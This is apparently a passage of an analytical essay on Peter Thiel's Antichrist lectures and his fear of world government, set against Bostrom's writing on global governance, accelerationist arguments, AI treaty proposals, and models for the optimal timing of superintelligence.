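Thiel told Hoover that he was filling a "plot hole" in two early twentieth-century novels, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charismatic man becomes ruler of the world, but neither author explains convincingly why everyone submits. Thiel thinks this is because nobody then could imagine weapons able to end civilization. After 1945, he argues, a would-be ruler could win power by constantly talking about Armageddon.

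In the New York Times interview, Thiel called one-world governance the "default political solution" to existential risks. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, by his friend Joe Lonsdale, takes up the phrase. Thiel also argued that part of such a system already exists, because other countries defer to the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactors. An inventor whom US regulators turn down therefore cannot simply build in Argentina. This resembles Hanson's worldwide culture of regulators, except that Thiel puts American agencies at its centre.

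Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, and recordings leaked. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he called the Antichrist of this century "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He said the Antichrist's "legionnaires" included Bostrom, the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Thiel said these people "argue for world government to stop science".

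He also described a growing system of tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance that makes it hard to hide money. This is his most concrete example of global control, but it only partly fits his theory. The Patriot Act did follow a frightening attack, but governments built much of the rest to collect taxes. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* quotes Thiel noting that the United States stayed out of the Common Reporting Standard, under which most other countries report financial accounts. Such a system can therefore cover most of the world without including the most powerful country.

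Thiel's first essay with Sam Wolfe, *Voyages to the End of the World*, appeared in *First Things* in October 2025. It traces the Antichrist through four works of fiction, beginning with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, whose scientists have almost complete power over nature. The two modern works matter most here. In the comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire kills millions of New Yorkers in a fake alien invasion, and the terrified superpowers form a world government. In the manga *One Piece*, a world government has ruled for 800 years and orders the execution of a scientist who reveals the technology it suppressed. *Watchmen* illustrates Thiel's second and third steps and *One Piece* his last two, though fiction can only show that such a sequence is imaginable.

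Thiel and Wolfe also write that nuclear weapons ended Bacon's programme, because science had created the means to destroy the world "and now the world sought the means to end science". They answer the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" with "Neither", and put their hope in new miracles and new technologies.

Thiel lectured on the same subject in Rome in March 2026, in a private series that was due to last four days (Fortune, 2026). The National Catholic Reporter wrote that the Catholic universities first associated with the event later denied official involvement. In July, Thiel and Wolfe published *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things, arguing that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times. They contrast Benedict with the theologian Hans Küng, who held that humanity could not survive without a shared global ethic. The essay barely mentions technology, but it suggests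 that a world state could arise through moral agreement instead of surveillance.

That same month, Thiel told the Aspen Ideas Festival that Pope Leo XIV's calls to regulate AI would slow American companies and help China, as Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* reports. This worry differs from the one in his lectures, because rules that held back America but not China would leave two rival powers rather than a world state without rivals.

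### Thiel's reading of Bostrom

During the Hoover interview, host Peter Robinson read out what he presented as a sentence from Bostrom's paper. Bostrom wrote that states can reliably solve their coordination problems only with "effective global governance". Robinson dropped the word "reliably" and added "challenges such as nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats". He may have meant the list as an explanation, but he did not say it was his own, and Thiel did not correct him.

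Bostrom discusses the nuclear and biological weapons on the list elsewhere in the paper, but his original sentence ends a passage about why policing within each state cannot stop states from attacking one another or make them all adopt the same rules. In that context it is close to a truism, since states need some dependable way to coordinate if they are to solve coordination problems between them. Robinson's version sounds like a claim that only global governance can deal with today's dangers. Bostrom also allows that strong multilateral institutions could provide the governance, while Thiel takes it to mean only a single world government.

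Thiel gets much of Bostrom's position right. Bostrom does combine global governance with extremely effective policing, and he would have other states compel a country to monitor its citizens if it refused. Thiel says that controlling AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", and Bostrom writes that in the High-tech Panopticon the authorities could see everything people type. But Bostrom designed the Panopticon for weapons an individual could use, not for an AI race between powerful developers.

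Thiel is wrong to tell Robinson that Bostrom's solution would "force people to not have too diverse a set of views". Bostrom counts enforced conformity among the dangers of surveillance, and he wants global governance so that science can continue. Thiel also leaves out that Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether to build such a regime. Thiel could still argue that the regime would stop science even if Bostrom didn't intend it to, but he would need reasons like Hanson's.

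### Whether fear would be enough

Bostrom partly agrees with Thiel about the power of fear. He thinks a clearly visible threat could scare states into a crash programme of universal surveillance. If terrorists with easily made bombs had destroyed a few great cities, he thinks, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. But he adds that without unmistakable evidence, the will to act "may never materialize". He therefore expects people to need a disaster, or something close to it, before they act, whereas Thiel thinks talk of disaster can be enough.

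Events after 1945 favour Bostrom. Thiel and Wolfe write that Wendell Willkie's *One World*, a plea for world government, became a huge bestseller in 1943. After Hiroshima, J. Robert Oppenheimer agreed that there could be no lasting peace without world government. In 1963, within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy called for an international system that could settle disputes and make disarmament possible. But even though people had seen two cities destroyed and prominent men were proposing world government as the remedy, the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads instead.

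Thiel can reply that anti-communism acted as the katechon. That is a reasonable account of the Cold War, but it implies that fear of annihilation was weaker than rivalry between states. If any power that resists a world state counts as a katechon, the theory can explain both why a world government arises and why it doesn't. The theory needs to specify when the restraint would fail.

### The accelerationists

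Accelerationists, who want AI and other technology to develop as fast as possible, share Thiel's dislike of central control but give much less weight to catastrophe. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen names stagnation and the precautionary principle as enemies. The principle is roughly that nobody should adopt a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. Andreessen blames it for blocking civilian nuclear power, and he counts "existential risk" among the slogans of a long campaign against technology. He also uses the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. This is a strong objection to a world authority that runs the economy. It is a weaker objection to one that only forbids a few acts, although even that authority would have to know which inventions are dangerous.

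Andreessen's "patron saints" include Beff Jezos and bayeslord, two pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022. Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) presents the growth of intelligence as a tendency of the physical universe that people should assist. Jezos, whose real name is Guillaume Verdon, considers AI more dangerous in a few hands than in many. Spreading a technology widely may be safer when the danger is concentrated political power, but it would be disastrous with Bostrom's easy bomb, because that danger comes from how many people have the weapon.

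### Two proposals for governing AI

In his third step, Thiel argues that a global danger leads to a global government. Two actual proposals for AI show the range of options short of that. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, is a much stricter plan, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

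| | Manchester Compact | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What is banned | Nothing specific so far. The planned subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use | Training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| Who is monitored | Presumably AI developers | Chip makers, owners of all but small clusters of AI chips, and researchers in the restricted fields |
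| Who may leave | Not yet negotiated | Any state, on a year's notice, but it must cooperate in showing that it will be unable to build the forbidden systems |
| How it ends | Not yet negotiated | No fixed date. The purpose is to wait until superintelligence can be built safely |

The Compact offers little support for Thiel's argument. Disclosure and outside checks are ordinary in aviation and medicine, and a government could later ignore a set of principles it had signed. A disaster might lead states to tighten the rules, but nothing in the Compact would make them do so.

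The draft treaty supports his argument much better. Its limit on computing is about a twentieth of the estimated amount used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so it would forbid new systems on the scale that leading companies already build. It also restricts research. A state that left would have to give up the capability it presumably wanted to regain, and the treaty allows the other members to act against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. These terms could keep a mistaken ban in place for a very long time.

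Even so, the treaty would not create a world state. Its members would keep their own armies, taxes and laws, and the treaty would depend on two great rivals continuing to agree. People could keep using existing AI, and other technologies could advance. In the terms used earlier, the treaty is a ban with some risk of lock-in. It amounts to general stagnation only if AI is the one technology that still matters. Thiel comes close to saying that it is, but he also objects to the idea that AI will dominate everything else.

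Inspectors would not have to record keystrokes either. Training a powerful system takes many specialized chips, which few firms can make, so inspectors can watch the chips and leave most people alone. MIRI concedes that better training methods could weaken the agreement. If researchers learned to train dangerous systems on far fewer chips, the coalition would have to lower its limits and inspect owners with fewer and fewer chips. It might eventually have to watch individuals, and the treaty would start to resemble Bostrom's Panopticon. This is a more plausible route from AI rules to mass surveillance than the one Thiel describes, because it requires neither an ambitious ruler nor a rise in public fear.

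### Palantir and the missing answer

Douthat raised the most obvious objection to Thiel, that the Antichrist might be glad to have the surveillance tools Palantir makes. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife raised it too. Thiel told Douthat that he did not think this was what he was doing. He went a little further in San Francisco, where he said that companies like PayPal and Palantir try to offer alternatives and "get partially co-opted", but would never be simply in step with Washington. That concedes the objection's main point, that governments can turn a tool to purposes its makers never intended. Bostrom's plan to build a surveillance system and leave it mostly unused carries the same danger.

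Other critics see self-interest in Thiel's argument. Arc summed up the San Francisco lectures as the view that the Antichrist is "anyone who opposes people like Peter Thiel". Thiel has money at stake in technology and taxation, and the people he suspects tend to be those who would regulate technology or raise taxes. His financial interests are a reason to check his examples carefully, but they do not refute the argument, much of which Caplan made years earlier without the theology.

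A harder objection is that Thiel never explains what to do about a real black ball. He accepts that some technologies are dangerous but told the Hoover Institution that it is "even more dangerous not to do them". That may be true of nuclear power or AI, but it cannot be true of Bostrom's easy bomb. He also argues that people should worry more about a world state than about Armageddon because hardly anyone worries about a world state. That neglect may be a reason to study the danger, but it does not make a world state more dangerous.

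Thiel has given partial answers. He expects a world state to fail even at its own task, so that AI might still "go mad" under it, but the only reason he gives is the order of events in the Bible. He told Hoover that he wants limited globalization instead of world government, with sceptics of free trade negotiating the trade treaties. In San Francisco he declined to give a "systematic formula" and told his listeners to think for themselves. None of this would help a government that had a few days to stop a published recipe for a pathogen that could kill billions.

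## What would be lost if advanced AI were never built

Bostrom, who Thiel says wants to stop science, has warned that fear could stop the technology he considers most important. In a November 2023 interview with UnHerd, he said it would be "tragic" if humanity never developed advanced AI. He thinks every path to a really great future leads through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, although he expects the transition to be dangerous.

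Bostrom had begun to worry that society might "overshoot" in its reaction against AI. People move in herds, he said, and AI could become so stigmatized that nobody could say anything good about it. This might lead to a "permafrost", a permanent ban that keeps advanced AI from ever being built. He thought this was unlikely, but more likely than he had a year earlier.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023) quotes a longer version of the conversation, in which Bostrom explained how such a ban might last. Governments could use the AI they already have for surveillance, propaganda and censorship to lock in whatever orthodoxy prevailed. Hanson's regulators, who copy one another, could also spread a ban around the world, but they might later change their minds, and the lock-in Bostrom described would make such a reversal harder.

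Bostrom still wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was in 2023. He told UnHerd that he would like society to reach the best level of concern "and stop there", but he doubted that anyone could control public fear so precisely.

### Accelerationists claim a convert

Jordan Chase-Young posted part of the transcript online and said Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk". The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the post, writing "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist". Mowshowitz traces the phrase to Thiel's habit of calling Bostrom the Antichrist. Andreessen's response, "FFS", was less favorable.

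Mowshowitz called Chase-Young's summary highly misleading. Bostrom had spent about the first 80 per cent of the interview on the dangers of AI. He did answer "Yeah" when the interviewer asked whether he regretted his focus on risk, but he explained that almost nobody had worked on controlling AI for decades, and that now people did, there was less need to add to the concern. That is a reason to work on something else now, but it does not mean the earlier warnings were a mistake.

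His view of a permanent ban was not unusual among people who fear AI. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, the institute behind the strict draft treaty, had written in 2022 that its leaders would consider never building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, "the worst catastrophe in history". But Bensinger disagreed with Bostrom about probabilities, and thought society was far more likely to do too little than too much. Mowshowitz put the chance of a permanent ban between 1 and 10 per cent, provided that AGI is not too hard to build and civilization survives the next few decades. He also doubted that any orthodoxy could last as long as Bostrom feared.

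### Which danger should come first

Bostrom gave UnHerd another reason not to wait too long to build advanced AI. He argued that advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence could each destroy humanity. If superintelligence comes last, humanity has to survive all three, but if it comes first and goes well, it could protect people from the other two.

Suppose AI and two other technologies each carry a 10 per cent risk of destroying humanity. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent. If AI comes first and removes the other two risks, the total risk is 10 per cent. Never building AI would leave the other two risks, which combine to 19 per cent, and would also forfeit any benefits AI could have brought.

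Building AI first loses its advantage if haste raises the AI risk above 27.1 per cent, because facing AI last at 10 per cent is then safer. Waiting might also reduce the AI risk below 10 per cent. If the risk is a when AI comes first and b when it comes last, building AI first is safer only if a is below 0.19 + 0.81b. Even if waiting made AI perfectly safe, building it first would still be safer as long as its risk was under 19 per cent.

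This assumes that AI removes the other risks completely. If it only halved them, the total risk if AI came first would be 18.8 per cent instead of 10. AI might also make the other dangers arrive sooner. Bostrom now warns that specialized systems short of AGI could spread the ability to make bioweapons. Humanity would then face that danger before it had the superintelligence that was supposed to prevent it.

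### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. This loss is the "bleeding" of value he mentioned in a 2019 note. He now measures it in lost years of life and treats it as the main harm of waiting.

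The simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, they would have about 1,400 years left. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so when x is below 97.1 per cent.

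The result depends almost entirely on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33.3 per cent. *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, reports a similar finding by the economist Chad Jones. In his model, even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, but longer lives could.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. The risk of a fatal launch starts at p₀ and falls at a constant rate r. The yearly risk of death is m₀ = 1/40 before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Someone alive today can then expect this many more years if the launch comes after t years:

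E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second counts the years after it, multiplied by the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if that comes out negative. The table gives some of Bostrom's results. The figures in brackets apply a discount rate of 3 per cent, which means that people care less about a year of life the further off it is.

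| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none (none) | none (none) | none (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | none (none) | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% | 7 months (7.5 months) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

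Most of the delays are short, but the risk at launch can still be high. If waiting helps at all, the formula without discounting gives a risk of (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) at the best moment to launch, whatever the starting risk was. That is 3.4 per cent if the risk falls by 50 per cent a year, and 18.6 per cent if it falls by 10 per cent a year. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, the figure is 69 per cent, and a government that followed the formula would launch a system that it thought would probably kill everyone.

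Discounting the future also matters more than Bostrom's emphasis on modest delays suggests. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, distant centuries count for little, and the highest risk worth accepting to build advanced AI now rather than never falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

Bostrom thinks safety researchers will learn fastest just after AGI exists, when they can test the real system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for almost four months, then 25 per cent a year for a year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause before full deployment is about 16 months. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

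### Future generations and consent

The paper counts only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work, but the choice is surprising because he argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström (2026) accuses him of framing the paper so that he can argue for haste and, if anyone objects, say he was only exploring one moral view.

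In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible one. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Earlier generations had nothing like AI to bet on, but the objection shows how little anyone not yet born counts in the calculation.

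The best delay before launching superintelligence can be much longer if the aim is to protect humanity as a whole rather than each individual. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. A model of this kind replaces each person's 2.5 per cent yearly risk of death with the yearly chance that something other than AI ends civilization. Suppose that chance is 0.1 per cent, and the AI risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The best delay is then about 38 years, with a 0.9 per cent risk at launch, compared with 9 years and 18.6 per cent when the individual risk of death is used. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

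The two ways of counting also lead to different conclusions about permanent bans. In Bostrom's model, 92 per cent of the people now alive would die before a 100-year pause ended, so for them it would be as bad as a permanent ban. For humanity as a whole, a century's delay would do little harm, but a ban that nobody could ever lift would be a catastrophe.

Häggström's other main objection concerns consent. A surgical patient can refuse the operation, but most of humanity would have no say in the launch of a superintelligence. He would require the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, pointed out that people want things besides more years of life, such as happy children or a world that doesn't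 end. Bostrom answered that he had considered love for children, which favours waiting, and that love for ageing parents favours haste. He added that his analysis could inform a decision without settling who should make it.

The objection is strong, because nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. But Häggström's condition would amount to a worldwide ban until a majority agreed, and some authority would have to enforce it. A ban would also lead to deaths among people who never consented to it.

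The model also allows for only two outcomes, universal death or a long and good life. One commenter thought it more likely that a few powerful people would use AI to dominate everyone else. Bostrom can hardly dismiss this, since he had told UnHerd that AI might let a regime make itself immune to overthrow. If such outcomes are likely, the case for an early launch is weaker than his figures imply.

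### Pauses that might never end

Bostrom's 2026 paper also says more than his earlier work about how global governance could stop AI permanently. He compares pauses according to who imposes them:

- **A leading company** could spend its lead over competitors on extra safety work. This pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.
- **A national government** could impose a moratorium. It could last much longer, especially if it grew out of a political movement that had made the idea of superintelligence shameful.
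- **An international agreement** could prohibit development everywhere. With tight enforcement, there would be nowhere left for the work to continue, and Bostrom thinks the machinery of enforcement might itself lead towards global totalitarianism. With loose enforcement, the least cooperative states would carry on.

Bostrom describes how a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone intending it. A swimmer who dreads cold water may keep deciding to go in later, and officials could keep postponing a launch date in the same way. The officials might also always be people who are neither very old nor very ill, and who would personally gain from waiting a few more decades. By the time those decades had passed, new officials would have the same reason to wait. Competition would probably break this cycle, but an international body with broad discretion over timing would have no competitors.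 This account explains more specifically than Thiel's how the permanent ban he fears could come about, and it doesn't require a tyrant.

A less centralized arrangement would avoid some of this danger. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under a government's safety rules, while people and governments worldwide buy shares. The host government could halt development until the companies met its standards, but would promise not to nationalize them. Foreign investors would share the profits and have some votes, which might make rival states less desperate to win the race. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo" and said he did not hold it with great conviction.

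He argues that it would also be fairer than a project owned by the American government, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini index of 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. A national project that all Americans owned equally would score 0.96. The difference is small and both arrangements are very unequal, although taxes on the companies could spread the benefits further.

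The proposal would create no authority able to forbid AI everywhere, so it carries little risk of entrenching stagnation. For the same reason, it could not stop a reckless state from racing ahead. Bostrom thinks rivals might hold back if the danger became overwhelmingly clear, but in 2019 he warned against relying on such last-minute cooperation. In one version, the host government would restrict access to chips for the competitors of a single favoured company, which would concentrate a great deal of power in one country.

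### Whether standing still is safe

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok goes further than Bostrom and argues that new knowledge is humanity's main protection. He draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that people can learn to solve any problem if the laws of physics allow a solution. On this view, a society that gives up progress to avoid black balls is still exposed to diseases, asteroids and dangers nobody has foreseen, and has fewer ways to respond.

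As a criticism of Bostrom, Tabarrok's argument overstates what Bostrom recommends, because Bostrom does not propose giving up progress. It also works only if the protective knowledge arrives in time. A cure that researchers could find in ten years would not help against a pathogen that anyone can make today.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) examines mathematically whether faster growth makes catastrophe more or less likely. Stagnation is not safe if a dangerous technology already exists, because the yearly risk continues for as long as the stagnation lasts. Many economists had assumed that stagnation was perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

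Growth can lower the risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) give the yearly risk as proportional to C^ε × x^β, where C is consumption and x is the share of output that people consume instead of giving it up for safety. If ε is 1 and β is 2, then each time C doubles, x must fall by more than 29 per cent for the risk to fall.

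Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent today, and society must pass through a century at 1 per cent before it becomes safe. Its chance of surviving that century is 37 per cent, or 61 per cent if it develops twice as fast and gets through in 50 years. Standing still, with the risk staying at 0.1 per cent, gives better odds than the slow passage for about 1,000 years and worse odds after that. A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that speeding up might not be worthwhile if the peak risk is high enough. The objection is partly right, since with a peak of 3 per cent, standing still would be safer than the slow passage for about 3,000 years. But if society is going to pass through the dangerous period anyway, doing so faster is still safer.

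The claim that faster growth makes the world safer holds only if the yearly risk depends on which technologies exist, and not on how quickly they arrive. Bostrom has long distinguished such "state" risks, which accumulate over time, from "step" risks, which come with a particular transition. Drawing a ball from his urn of inventions is a step risk. If each of 100 inventions has a 1 per cent chance of destroying civilization when it appears, the total risk is 63 per cent, however quickly they appear. If haste leaves less time for testing and raises each chance to 1.5 per cent, the total rises to 78 per cent, so faster growth makes the world more dangerous. Launching a superintelligence is largely a step risk, so the growth model supports a race for AI much less than it supports economic growth in general. In an earlier version of the model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) also limited the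 claim to acceleration that is neutral between sectors, which a rush into AI alone would not be.

The model's second way of lowering risk requires somebody to choose safety as society grows richer. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI running the economy might not make that choice if its values became fixed before it recognized that growth was creating the danger. States might not choose safety either. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early version of the model, pointed out that fear of conquest can drive states to build dangerous technology however rich they are. That fear is one of the problems Bostrom wants global governance to solve.
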